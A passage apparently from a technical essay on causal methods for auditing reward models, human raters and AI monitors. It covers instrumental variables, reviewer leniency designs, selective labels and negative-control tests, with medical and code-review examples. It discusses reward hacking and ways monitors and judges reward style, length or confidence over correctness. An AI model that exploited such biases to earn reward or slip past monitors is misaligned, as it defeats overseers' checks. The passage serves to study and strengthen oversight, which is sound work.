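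Small imbalances in the training data may have contributed to this. In a sample of 2,500 training examples, when only one of the two answers contained jargon, people chose that answer 54.4% of the time. A reward model that learns this weak pattern can apply it far too strongly when two answers differ mainly in how much jargon they contain.

To correct the models, Bharadwaj and colleagues used *counterfactual data augmentation*, which adds artificially altered examples to the training data. They took pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, which was still labeled the loser. They then trained the reward models further on these pairs, mixed with ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

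Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Miscalibration fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and only 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery.

How the researchers built the training pairs may explain some of the overcorrection. The winning and losing answers already differed in content, and the added feature was always on the losing side. These pairs teach a model that lists are bad, when the aim was to teach it that a list alone doesn't make an answer better. A stricter version could include pairs with the same content in two formats and label them as ties.

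Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, avoid rewriting answers because they argue that it is very hard to turn an answer of length 100 into an otherwise identical one of length 50. They instead group answers by length and penalise the reward model when its scores are distributed differently across the groups. This is easier to apply, but if longer answers are in fact better, the penalty can stop the model from rewarding real quality. A less drastic version applies the penalty separately to the chosen and the rejected answers, so the chosen answers can still be longer on average and score higher.

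Bharadwaj and colleagues' examples show how hard it is to rewrite an answer so that only one feature changes. One short answer says that exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version adds jogging, a target of 30 minutes a day and a stress hormone, and says only that people "may" benefit. A judge who prefers one version could be responding to any of these changes. For vagueness, the problem is unavoidable, because an answer can't become vaguer without losing specific information. Rewriting twice helps with traces of the rewriting process that both rewrites share, but not with facts that appear in only one of them.

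Even perfect rewriting would not correct the mistakes of whoever judges the pairs. Miscalibration was measured against the human majority's choice, which is a judgment, not an outcome. Before the extra training, the reward models chose the flattering version less often than people did. Training made them choose it even less often, so their measured miscalibration rose. If the flattery did not make those answers better, part of that rise was an improvement in the reward models' choices.

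Comparing tidy and untidy versions of the same code can reveal a reviewer's preference for tidiness, but not a security hole that the reviewer overlooks in both. After a correction for tidiness, the two versions would get the same score, which would still be too high because the reviewer missed the hole.

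## Instrumental variables from differences between reviewers

Active comparators give misleading results when reviewers choose between two responses according to risks that the log doesn't record. Random assignment can avoid this problem. If a team assigns code changes by lottery, a cautious reviewer and a relaxed one receive equally risky work on average, but the cautious one orders more tests. If the tests are the only thing the two do differently, any systematic difference in later defects must come from the tests. The assignment is then an *instrument*, a source of variation that affects the outcome only by changing a decision.

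### Four assumptions and a ratio

Let Z be 1 if a change goes to the cautious reviewer and 0 if it goes to the relaxed one. D(z) is 1 if the change would get extra testing under reviewer z. Y(z, d) is 1 if the change would cause a defect under reviewer z with testing decision d.

| Assumption | Meaning | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The reviewers test different shares of the changes | average D(1) ≠ average D(0) |
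| Independence | Who gets a change has nothing to do with how risky it is | Z is independent of every D(z) and Y(z, d) |
| Exclusion | The reviewer affects defects only through testing | Y(1, d) = Y(0, d) |
| Monotonicity | The cautious reviewer tests everything the relaxed one would | D(1) ≥ D(0) for every change |

Walker, Sanderson and colleagues (2024), in *Reading and conducting instrumental variable studies*, a guide for medical researchers, define an instrument by the first three assumptions. Those three only confine the effect to a range, usually a wide one, so most studies add a fourth. Monotonicity is a common choice, and another is that the treatment has the same effect on everyone. The estimate itself is a ratio, called the Wald estimator:

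effect = (average Y when Z = 1 − average Y when Z = 0) / (average D when Z = 1 − average D when Z = 0)

In the earlier example, a reviewer tested 240 of 1,000 changes, and 86 of the thousand caused defects. Suppose a more cautious colleague receives a similar thousand and tests everything the first reviewer would have, plus 20 more risky changes and 160 more ordinary ones. The 180 extra tests prevent 8 defects, which leaves 78. The estimate is (0.078 − 0.086) / (0.420 − 0.240), or −0.044, so testing lowers the defect rate by 4.4 percentage points. Tested changes had a defect rate 7.3 points higher than untested ones, which had made testing look harmful. The analyst now gets the direction right without any record of which changes were risky.

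The 4.4-point effect applies only to the 180 changes whose testing depends on the reviewer. Economists call this a *local average treatment effect*. Among the changes that the first reviewer tested, which were riskier, testing lowered the rate by 14.2 points.

Without monotonicity, the formula can get the direction of the effect wrong. Suppose the colleague tests 120 risky changes and 280 ordinary ones. That is 160 more tests in total but 40 fewer on risky changes, and defects rise from 86 to 89. The formula then gives an estimate that testing raises the defect rate by 1.9 percentage points, although it actually halves the rate for both kinds of change.

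### Doctors' habits as an instrument

Doctors also tend to favour particular antidepressants, and patients don't usually choose a doctor for that reason. Davies, Gunnell and colleagues (2013), in *Physicians' prescribing preferences were a potential instrument for patients' actual prescriptions*, compared two classes of these drugs, tricyclics and SSRIs. Nobody records a doctor's preference directly, so the researchers used the antidepressant that the same doctor had most recently prescribed to another first-time patient as a proxy. Their data covered 886,735 people in Britain who received a first antidepressant from one of 6,555 doctors between 1995 and 2010.

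The instrument was clearly relevant, since a doctor who had last prescribed a tricyclic was 14.9 percentage points more likely to prescribe one to the next patient. To check independence, the researchers compared patients' characteristics both by the drug they received and by the drug their doctor had given the previous patient.

| Characteristic | Tricyclic minus SSRI, by drug received | Tricyclic minus SSRI, by doctor's previous prescription |
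|---|---|---|
| Over 40 | 21.3 points | 2.5 points |
| More than five prescriptions in the past year | 22.5 points | 2.1 points |
| Earlier diagnosis of depression | −19.0 points | −2.6 points |
| Earlier diagnosis of self-harm | 0.0 points | 0.2 points |

By a summary measure of all the characteristics, the imbalance was 83% smaller for the instrument. This figure overstates the benefit, because the Wald estimator divides by 0.149, which multiplies any remaining bias by 6.7. The age gap of 2.5 points therefore causes as much bias as a gap of 16.8 points would in an ordinary comparison, only about a fifth less than the original 21.3. Davies and colleagues made this correction for 12 characteristics and expected less bias from the instrument for nine of them.

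The researchers also compared one SSRI, paroxetine, with the others. Here the doctor's previous prescription predicted the next one more strongly, at 27.7 points, but the instrument was expected to reduce bias for only six of the 12 characteristics. Doctors had also prescribed paroxetine less often over the years. A patient whose doctor had last prescribed it was 49 points more likely to have started treatment before 2004, so they had to adjust for the year. Reviewers' strictness could similarly shift whenever a lab changes its guidelines or releases a new model.

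About 395,000 patients had linked hospital and death records, and 608 of them died by suicide or went to hospital for self-harm within three months. A conventional regression found 0.11 fewer such events per 100 patients on tricyclics (95% confidence interval, 0.14 to 0.08 fewer). The instrument gave an estimate of 0.04 fewer (0.21 fewer to 0.13 more). Adding the doctor's seven most recent prescriptions gave 0.10 fewer (0.20 fewer to 0.01 more).

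These results are consistent with the conventional estimate being either unbiased or badly wrong. The interval from the single-prescription instrument is nearly six times as wide as the conventional one, and matching the conventional precision would take roughly 30 times as many patients. The exclusion assumption is also hard to check, since doctors who favour tricyclics might differ in other aspects of care. Davies and colleagues tried allowing for a separate effect of each doctor, but the interval became too wide to rule much out.

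Prescribing habits have worked better as an instrument in research on COX-2 inhibitors, a class of painkillers designed to be gentler on the stomach. Doctors tended to give these drugs to patients who already had a high risk of stomach problems. Conventional methods found little difference in complications between them and older painkillers. Davies and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that used doctors' preferences as the instrument and found fewer complications with the new drugs, as randomised trials had.

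### Strict and lenient examiners

Economists use the same idea to study bail judges, loan officers and patent examiners, some of whom say yes more often than others. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) gives a practical guide to the method and reanalyses 32,514 first-time patent applications from American startups. The patent office sends each application to a specialist unit, and many units then assign an examiner by the last digit of the application's serial number. Within a unit and year, the choice of examiner is nearly random. Seven of eight characteristics of the startups before the decision showed no significant relationship to the examiner's leniency. The reanalysis also found that approval led to more patents later.

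Leniency is hard to measure when each examiner has few cases. If a reviewer has handled only five changes, releasing one more of them raises the measured release rate by 20 percentage points, and the reviewer may have released it because it looked safe. Measured leniency then partly reflects the safety of the code, which is the bias the instrument was supposed to remove. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend a method that leaves each case out when it measures the leniency of that case's examiner. In the patent data, the usual method overstated precision, giving standard errors three to four times smaller than the recommended method did.

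Monotonicity is a strong assumption in these studies. It requires all examiners to rank the cases in the same order and differ only in the threshold they apply. This can fail for code reviewers, because one may worry about security and another about speed, and because less skilled reviewers make more mistakes. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a study of radiologists in which differences in skill explained about 40% of the variation in leniency.

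A weaker condition is often enough. For any given case, the examiners who would approve it need only be more lenient on average than those who would refuse it. Some courts assign several judges to one case, which lets researchers see how often judges rank cases differently. According to research that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite, such disagreements occur but are too mild to distort the estimates much. Where each case has one examiner, researchers can check indirectly by comparing examiners with equal approval rates, whose cases should turn out equally well. If two code reviewers both release 80% of their changes but one reviewer's changes have twice as many defects, at least one of the assumptions has failed.

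### What a strict reviewer hides

Differences in leniency also help with selective labels, because a lenient reviewer approves some changes that a strict one would reject, which lets the team observe their outcomes. Suppose a team randomly assigns 1,000 changes to each of two reviewers.

| | Released | Defects among released changes | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient reviewer | 900 | 63 (7.0%) | 100 |
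| Strict reviewer | 700 | 28 (4.0%) | 300 |
| Difference | 200 | 35 (17.5%) | |

If the strict reviewer releases only changes that the lenient one would also release, the difference between the rows describes the 200 changes on which they disagree. Their defect rate is (63 − 28) / 200, or 17.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 27%. A model trained on all 1,600 released changes would learn a rate of 5.7%, so it would greatly underestimate the risk of the borderline changes. The data contain no outcomes for the 100 changes that even the lenient reviewer withholds.

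Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, work out what such data can reveal about all cases, including the withheld ones. Let D now be 1 if a reviewer releases the change. For cases that look alike in the log, they give the formula

overall defect rate = covariance of D × Y and Z / covariance of D and Z

With two reviewers, this is the same ratio as before, 17.5%. Chen and colleagues prove that it equals the overall rate only under the extra condition that the reviewer's influence on whether a change is released is unrelated to the change's hidden risk. That would be true if the log contained everything that predicts defects, or if the hidden reasons for withholding a change had nothing to do with defects. The researchers think the condition is often implausible.

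Without the extra condition, the data only bound the overall defect rate. Each reviewer's lower bound assumes that every withheld change was sound, and the upper bound assumes that every one was defective. The range is 6.3% to 16.3% for the lenient reviewer and 2.8% to 32.8% for the strict one. Both received the same mix of changes, so the overall rate must lie in both ranges, between 6.3% and 16.3%. If the counts are exact, the overall rate cannot be 17.5%, so the extra condition fails here. The ratio is still a sensible estimate of the defect rate among the 200 borderline changes.

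The strict reviewer does not narrow the bounds in this case, but a further assumption would. For example, assuming that the 100 changes nobody releases are at least as risky as the 200 borderline ones would raise the lower bound to about 8%.

Chen and colleagues also train classifiers to do as well as possible in the worst case the bounds allow. They tested this on 10,459 home loans whose repayment was known, hiding some outcomes according to the decisions of ten simulated loan officers. The method's advantage over training on the visible outcomes alone grew as the hidden variable had more influence on the officers' decisions. The method also beat a version based on the single-number formula, even when the data met that formula's condition. The researchers suggest this is because the formula uses ratios, which are harder to estimate than the averages used for the bounds.

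Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed an older method that avoids estimating the hidden outcomes. It starts with the cases a lenient decision-maker released, because their outcomes are known. In the code example, a team could let an AI monitor withhold 200 of the 900 changes the lenient reviewer released. If the remaining 700 contain fewer than 28 defects, the monitor has done better than the strict reviewer at the same release rate.

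### The changes nobody releases

More data from the same reviewers won't reveal the other 100 outcomes. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example in which people see the outcomes of only a quarter of cases. Half of the outcomes they see are 0 and half are 1, so a model that always predicts 0 and one that always predicts 1 look equally good. The first is much better if every hidden outcome is 0, and the reverse is true if every hidden outcome is 1, but the records are identical in both situations.

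Mansouri narrows the possibilities by assuming a limit, Γ, on how far the odds of an outcome can differ between hidden and visible cases that look alike. If an analyst had only the strict reviewer's log and chose Γ = 2, the 4% defect rate among released changes would imply a rate between 2.0% and 7.7% among withheld ones. The lenient reviewer's results rule out that range. Of the strict reviewer's 300 withheld changes, the 200 borderline ones would have caused about 35 defects, so the rate is at least 11.7% even if the other 100 had no defects. Mansouri's method takes Γ from outside the data, but a second reviewer's results could be used to check it.

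If a team can pay to uncover some hidden outcomes, Mansouri's method starts with those that would most reduce uncertainty about the model's largest errors per dollar spent. In experiments with loans whose repayment was already known, uncovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes in this order removed a median of 61% of that uncertainty, compared with 16% when the outcomes were chosen at random.

Bounds can also be enough to justify a decision. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* shows that, under certain measures of accuracy and fairness, one can sometimes find an algorithm that is more accurate for two groups of people and no less fair than the existing one, whatever the missing outcomes are.

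An AI system that decides which actions to run creates the same gap in its own training data. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes a gate that blocks actions it predicts will have little value. If the gate wrongly blocks an action, nobody sees the outcome, so nothing corrects the prediction. Every action therefore needs some minimum chance of running. Choosing more randomly among the actions above the gate's threshold doesn't help, because those below it still never run.

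In the code example, the team might release 10 of the 100 withheld changes at random. If three of them caused defects, the estimate for all 100 would be 30, though a sample this small makes it very rough. The team could avoid causing real defects by running the changes in an isolated copy of the system, but it might then miss problems that appear only in real use.

Some outcomes can never be observed, including those of some patients in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), which studies predictions of neurological recovery. It scores models in the usual way on patients whose outcomes are certain, and uses experts' guesses about what would have happened to the others. Keeping the two groups separate is wise, because the guesses are judgments, and a model could score well on them by learning what the experts tend to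 believe.

### When the verdict is the label

Exclusion holds automatically in Chen and colleagues' setting because the reviewer affects only whether anyone finds out about a defect, not whether the change contains it. Real code reviewers often do more. If the strict reviewer also leaves comments that lead the programmer to fix a bug, the reviewer has changed the outcome itself, and the comparison no longer isolates the decision to release.

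The problem is worse when the reviewer's verdict is also the training label. Suppose developers train a reward model on the approvals, using 900 "yes" labels from the lenient reviewer and 700 from the strict one. The reviewer affects the label directly, so exclusion fails by definition. Using approval as both treatment and outcome in the Wald estimator gives (0.9 − 0.7) / (0.9 − 0.7) = 1, which is uninformative because the two variables are the same.

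A simple equation shows what differences between reviewers can reveal:

label = quality + error shared by all reviewers + this reviewer's own error

If two reviewers receive the same mix of changes, subtracting one reviewer's average label from the other's cancels the quality of the changes and the reviewers' shared error, leaving the difference between their individual errors. Random assignment can therefore show that one reviewer is stricter about long functions than another. But if every reviewer overlooks the same kind of security hole, the comparison will show no difference.

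Individual errors are still worth removing. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent annotators from datasets of human ratings. This reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The choice of annotators therefore affects the labels, but consistent annotators can still share the same errors.

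Statistical methods for combining annotators' judgments often assume that annotators make mistakes independently. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates each annotator's reliability and the hidden "true" preference at the same time. Its formula relies on this assumption when it multiplies the annotators' error probabilities. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time on a question with two equally likely answers, and their errors are independent, an answer they all agree on has a 98.5% probability of being right. If they always make the same mistakes, the probability is still 80%. If only one annotator noticed the security hole, such a method would give that annotator a low reliability estimate.

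Huang and colleagues say that their "true preference" is a way of summarising votes and need not be objectively correct. Annotators can also share errors without sharing beliefs. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions alter the state of many raters at once and distort their labels in the same direction.

### Two proposals for using instruments in alignment

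Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose using the reward model itself as an instrument in *Aligning as Debiasing*. They wanted to stop a language model from producing toxic or biased text. The model may have learned, for example, that expressions of certainty often appear near insults. In their causal diagram, the language model is the treatment, its text is the outcome, and the training data and the prompt are confounders. They require that the reward model not inherit biases from the training data or the prompt, and that it affect the text only by changing the language model.

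The second requirement is reasonable, because a reward model writes no text itself. The first is much harder to meet, because developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model, so it can pick up the same associations. A lottery makes the choice of reviewer independent of the code, but nothing comparable makes the reward model independent of the confounders.

Xia and colleagues also don't calculate an instrumental-variable estimate. They weight each training example by the rescaled absolute difference between the rewards for the original model's answer and the new answer. An example whose reward rises from 0.2 to 0.9 gets the same weight as one whose reward falls from 0.9 to 0.2.

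With the weighting, the text's average toxicity was 0.049 as scored by the reward model used in training, compared with 0.083 after ordinary reinforcement learning. Two other toxicity measures also fell, from 0.175 to 0.145 and from 0.078 to 0.057. These results are evidence that the weighting is a useful training technique, but they don't show that the reward model was a valid instrument. Weighting examples by how much their reward changed could help even if the reward model made the same mistakes as its raters.

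Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, suggests using an instrumental variable to counter reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without giving people what they want. Developers would randomly assign templates that set an answer's format independently of its content. A ratio of covariances would then estimate how an answer's quality affects people's preferences, without the influence of length, bullet points or a confident tone.

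Fokoué requires the instrument to affect preference only through true quality, but a template changes the format, which raters can see. Suppose each extra point of quality raises the rating by one point. A template improves quality by 0.1 points because it makes the answer clearer, and its neat layout adds 0.4 points to the rating directly. The formula gives (0.1 + 0.4) / 0.1 = 5, five times the true effect. If the template doesn't change quality, the instrument isn't relevant and the denominator is zero. Random templates would be more useful for measuring how much raters favour a format, which the paired versions of an answer also measure.

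A better instrument would change whether an answer is correct without changing how it looks. For instance, a lab could randomly give a coding model either the current manual for a software library or an outdated one, and see how much the ratings differ between the two groups. To use the formula, though, the lab would have to measure how often the code worked in each group. It would then already have outcomes it could use to train or check the reward model.

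### What a lab would have to record and randomise

Studies have used leniency designs on patents and bail decisions, and Chen and colleagues tested their method on simulated loan decisions. Applying leniency designs to AI oversight is still an analogy, and the usual ways of training on preferences discard information that these designs need. *PEBS* points out that standard reward-model training drops the annotator's identity. Huang and colleagues note that most existing methods merge conflicting judgments into a single binary label, which hides how far the annotators disagreed. To estimate the effect of its reviewers' decisions, a lab would need considerably more information than the reviewers' IDs.

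| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| A permanent ID for each reviewer or grader | To measure leniency |
| Who was available, and the rule that chose among them | To compare only cases that could have gone to either reviewer |
| The original assignment, even if a colleague took over | To keep reviewers from undoing the lottery by swapping cases |
| The work as submitted, and every later comment, test and edit | To see whether reviewers affect the outcome in other ways |
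| Withheld cases as well as released ones | To calculate release rates and bounds |
| Later defects, counted the same way for every reviewer | To have an outcome that isn't another verdict |

The lottery can run separately within each area of the code, so specialists still review what they understand. If a team assigns whole shifts at random instead of single changes, it has to analyse the results by shift, and it will need more data. Even with single changes, halving the width of the 8% to 27% interval in the earlier example would take about 4,000 changes per reviewer.

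The team could test monotonicity directly by sending a random subset of changes to two reviewers who don't see each other's verdicts. If the strict reviewer often approves changes that the lenient one rejects, the two aren't applying the same ranking with different cutoffs. The team could then estimate how much this distorts its results before relying on them.

An automated monitor can satisfy monotonicity by design. Suppose it gives each action a risk score, and the lab randomly sets the blocking threshold at 0.6 or 0.8. Every action that runs under the lower threshold would also run under the higher one, so the lab can estimate the risk of actions that score between 0.6 and 0.8 from the difference in harm between the two thresholds. This works even if the monitor's scores are inaccurate, as long as the lab measures harm independently of the monitor.

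## Negative controls for reward models and monitors

An instrument can correct for hidden risk only if its assumptions hold, and the data can't fully confirm them. Researchers can still look for problems by repeating an analysis where they know there is no effect. If the analysis shows one anyway, something else is producing it. Epidemiologists call the variable they use for this check a *negative control*. Economists and political scientists often use the term "placebo test", though according to *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*, they have no agreed definition of it.

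Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen popularised the term "negative control" in epidemiology in 2010. In *Negative controls and how to use them*, Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) require that a control have no causal link to the variable under study and that it share the suspected bias. A *negative control outcome* is therefore an outcome that the treatment can't affect but that has the same sources of bias as the real outcome. A *negative control exposure* can't affect the outcome but has the same sources of bias as the real treatment.

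*Spotlight influenza* (Baum, Kulathinal and Auranen, 2021) used a negative control outcome to check how well flu vaccines protect older people in Finland. The study followed about a million people aged 65 to 100 each season. People with chronic illnesses are more likely to get vaccinated and to catch flu, which can make the vaccine look less effective than it is. The researchers therefore looked at hospital visits for respiratory infections between July and September, when hardly any flu circulates, so the vaccine has almost nothing to prevent.

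In the summer of 2013, vaccinated people had these visits at 1.40 times the rate of unvaccinated people (95% confidence interval, 1.33 to 1.47), probably because of confounding by indication. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, earlier vaccination, past nights in hospital and chronic illness, the ratio fell to 1.08 (1.01 to 1.15). In the next six summers, the adjusted ratio was between 1.00 and 1.07. The researchers concluded that the same adjustment was good enough for their winter estimates.

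*Association of Influenza Vaccination With SARS-CoV-2 Infection and Associated Hospitalization and Mortality* gives an example of a negative control exposure. Older people who had a flu vaccine were 22–24% less likely to catch the virus that causes COVID-19. But people who had a routine health check were also less likely to catch it, by 15%. A check-up can't block a virus, so part of the vaccine's apparent benefit was probably due to other differences between people who get vaccinated and people who don't.

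The shared-bias condition is easy to neglect. *Long COVID after breakthrough SARS-CoV-2 infection* compared people who got a flu vaccine on odd-numbered dates with people who got one on even-numbered dates. Whether the date is odd or even can't affect anyone's health, but health doesn't determine it either, so the comparison couldn't reveal bias from healthier people seeking out vaccines. It could still expose a data-processing mistake. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls. Only 4.3% of those papers explained why the control should share the bias.

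A software team that wants to know whether extra testing of a change prevents defects could use bugs found in the same file during the month before the change as a negative control. Testing the change can't affect those earlier bugs, but a reviewer who worries about a fragile file will order more tests for it. If changes that got extra tests still involve more earlier bugs after the analyst adjusts for everything in the log, some of the risk is probably missing from the log.

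### Testing an instrument

Davies, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *How to compare instrumental variable and conventional regression analyses using negative controls*, studied 175,140 patients prescribed either the stop-smoking drug varenicline or nicotine replacement. Doctors tended to give varenicline to healthier patients. The negative control outcome was urinary tract infection, which a stop-smoking drug shouldn't affect. In a conventional regression, varenicline patients had fewer of these infections, which suggests that the regression was confounded. An instrumental variable analysis, with the doctor's previous prescription as the instrument, found little evidence of a difference. This favours the instrumental variable analysis, although its estimates are less precise and so more likely to miss a real difference.

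Davies and colleagues then tested whether doctors' preferences affect patients in some other way. They looked at 101,861 people on antidepressants who saw a doctor on a day when that doctor prescribed a stop-smoking treatment to somebody else. A preference for varenicline can't help people who don't take it. They found little evidence that the preference was related to these patients' characteristics or health. Still, four of the 27 differences they report have confidence intervals that exclude zero, and chance alone would produce one or two.

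Flu research also supports using instruments. In one database, a conventional analysis found an apparent vaccine effect outside the flu season. According to *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias*, this effect disappeared when researchers analysed the same database with an instrument. Others had objected that flu still circulates in the months around the season, in which case the control may contain some real effect.

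By analogy, a team could test its random assignment of changes to a strict or a lenient reviewer. Old bugs should be equally common in the changes each reviewer receives. The team could also look at changes for which a written rule requires extra testing. If the strict reviewer's changes have fewer defects even there, that reviewer is probably preventing them in some way other than extra testing, perhaps through comments.

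### From detecting bias to correcting it

Subtracting the bias measured with a negative control can give the wrong effect. In the original example of 1,000 code changes, suppose that 60% of risky changes and 10% of ordinary ones involve an old bug. That makes 104 of the 240 tested changes (43.3%) and 96 of the 760 untested ones (12.6%), a gap of 30.7 percentage points that testing can't have caused. The defect rate was also 7.3 points higher for tested changes. Subtracting 30.7 from 7.3 gives an estimated effect of −23.4 points, but the true effect on the tested changes was −14.2.

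Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) explain in *Negative controls* that subtraction works only if confounding shifts the control and the outcome by the same amount. In the code example, confounding shifts old bugs by 30.7 points and defects by 21.5. The Finnish results also suggest that the two shifts can differ. The unadjusted summer ratio was highest in 2013, yet adjustment barely changed the vaccine's estimated effectiveness in the winter before.

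*Control outcome calibration* doesn't require equal shifts. It uses the outcome each case would have had without treatment as a stand-in for its hidden risk. If treatment adds the same amount θ to every outcome, an analyst can fit

control = β0 + β1 × treatment + β2 × outcome

and calculate θ = −β1 / β2. This requires that, among cases with the same untreated outcome, treatment is unrelated to the control. A version for yes-or-no outcomes doesn't need a constant effect but keeps this requirement, and in the code example it fails badly. Among untested changes, 25.4% of those that caused a defect involve an old bug, compared with 11.7% of the rest. To explain the 43.3% among tested changes, their defect rate without testing would have to be (43.3 − 11.7) / (25.4 − 11.7), or 231%. Whether a change causes a defect is too crude a measure of how risky it was.

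Adding a negative control exposure can solve the problem. Suppose a second reviewer marks worrying changes, and nobody else sees the marks, so they can't affect defects. This reviewer marks 75% of the risky changes and 50% of the ordinary ones.

| | Changes | Involve an old bug | Cause a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested, marked | 160 | 76 (47.5%) | 25 (15.6%) |
| Tested, unmarked | 80 | 28 (35.0%) | 9 (11.3%) |
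| Untested, marked | 390 | 54 (13.8%) | 30 (7.7%) |
| Untested, unmarked | 370 | 42 (11.4%) | 22 (5.9%) |

The analyst makes the same calculation for tested and untested changes:

slope = (defect rate if marked − defect rate if unmarked) / (old-bug rate if marked − old-bug rate if unmarked)

overall defect rate = defect rate if unmarked + slope × (old-bug rate among all 1,000 changes − old-bug rate if unmarked)

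The old-bug rate among all 1,000 changes is 20%. For tested changes the slope is 0.35, which gives a defect rate of 6% if every change had extra testing. For untested changes the slope is 0.7, which gives 12% if none had it. Both rates are correct, even though the analyst never learned which changes were risky.

The method relies on strong assumptions. Every combination of testing and marking must occur. Among equally risky changes, testing and marking must be unrelated to old bugs and to the defects a change would cause with or without testing. Both controls must also vary with risk, and if both are yes-or-no, the hidden risk can have only two levels.

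Small errors can also change the estimate. Three more old bugs logged among the untested, unmarked changes would raise it from 12% to 14.4%. In simulations by Penning de Vries and Groenwold, breaking the assumptions sometimes made the corrected estimate considerably more biased than a plain comparison. Negative controls are therefore safer for detecting bias than for correcting it.

### Four tests for a model

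A reward model or monitor may respond to the wrong things. A negative control for this is a case where output quality can't explain the score.

| Test | What stays fixed | Result without bias | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the wording | Whether the answer is correct | The same score | The model rewards style |
| Strip out the content | Traces, surface features and labels | No better than chance | The labels are predictable without the work itself |
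| Predict a label the output can't affect | Inputs and training method | No better than chance | The inputs reveal the reviewer or the conditions of review |
| Ask a question with no correct answer | The demand for a definite answer | An honest "can't tell" scores highest | Confidence earns reward without evidence |

The o3 experiment included a similar check, and the gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed fairly flat. Researchers have published versions of the tests on wording, content and unanswerable questions, mostly for AI judges and benchmarks. The test with an unaffected label is an analogy, and so is applying any of the four tests to a company's review logs.

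### Edits that matter and edits that don't

A judge that gave every answer the same score would pass the wording test perfectly. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore tested seven AI judges on whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence, using two kinds of edit. Harmless edits changed the formatting, tone or order of clauses. Other edits made the claim overreach, for example by removing "may" or extending a result from one river basin to all basins. Three people labelled the edits without knowing which sentence was the original, and the researchers kept only the edits that a majority read as intended.

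On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 56.1% on the edits that mattered. The judges changed their verdict more often when an edit made a claim broader (38.3%) than when it made a claim more confident (26.2%), and did so only 21% of the time when an edit removed a hedge. The researchers set each judge's cutoff so that it kept its verdict on at least 90% of harmless edits. A more sensitive cutoff might catch more overreaching claims, but with more false alarms.

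Harmless edits were hard to write. Early attempts to lengthen sentences added phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something the evidence doesn't contain. In one batch of 46 lengthened sentences, a majority of labellers thought the claim had changed in 67% of them. An automatic filter cut this to 11%, but the labellers still disagreed too often, so the researchers dropped these edits. Among the sentences they did grade, all seven judges tended to give longer ones better grades, but the correlations were weak (0.025 to 0.114).

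A team could test a reward model for code in the same way, by making two altered copies of a program, one reformatted and one with a small bug added. The reformatted copy should score the same as the original, and the copy with the bug should score lower.

### Predictions without the content

The hospital model that used only billing records was in effect a content-stripped test. In the same paper, Chen and colleagues ran another on public sets of paired answers, training simple programs to pick the preferred answer from surface features such as length, punctuation and the number of hedging words. The programs were right on 54.7% of pairs in RM-Bench, 62.4% in RewardBench and 67.4% in MT-Bench, whose labels are human votes, compared with 50% for guessing. A judge could therefore agree with these labels fairly often without understanding the answers.

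RewardBench tried to stop models from scoring well by favouring long answers, but it overcorrected. Always choosing the shorter answer is now right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench did better by writing answers at three levels of style and pairing them in every combination, so style rarely indicates which answer is preferred.

A failure here doesn't prove that the labels are wrong or that a particular reward model relies on surface features. Longer answers may sometimes be better, and Chen and colleagues couldn't tell whether MT-Bench's voters were rewarding length for its own sake. To test whether a monitor relies on surface features, a team could swap the tags, reviewer names and timestamps of two cases while leaving the code unchanged. If the swap changes the scores, the monitor is using those details.

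### A label the output can't affect

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) suggests checking whether a model also predicts an "impermissible proxy", something it isn't supposed to measure. If the model predicts the proxy just as well as the intended outcome, that is a reason to reject the claim that it measures the outcome.

In a review log, a suitable label would be the verdict the same reviewer gave on the previous, unrelated change. A harsh reviewer is more likely to reject both changes, but the current change can't affect the earlier verdict. The team would train a copy of its reward model to predict the earlier verdict from the current change. If changes go to reviewers at random and the inputs contain no clue to the reviewer's identity, the copy should do no better than chance.

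Success would mean that something in the inputs reveals the reviewer or the conditions of the review, and that the original model could be using it too. Without a lottery, success could have other explanations. For instance, one reviewer may get several changes in a row from the same careless programmer.

### Questions with no correct answer

A convincing answer is good evidence of a correct one only if convincing answers are rare when the answer is wrong. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, write the strength of the evidence as

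P(convincing | correct) / P(convincing | not correct)

In their running example, the two probabilities are 90% and 2%, a ratio of 45. If someone makes 20 independent attempts and presents only the most convincing one, the 2% rises to 33% and the ratio drops to about 3. Polishing the answer adds no evidence, and neither does a grade from another AI system that has no new information. To measure the denominator, researchers need cases where a convincing answer can't be correct.

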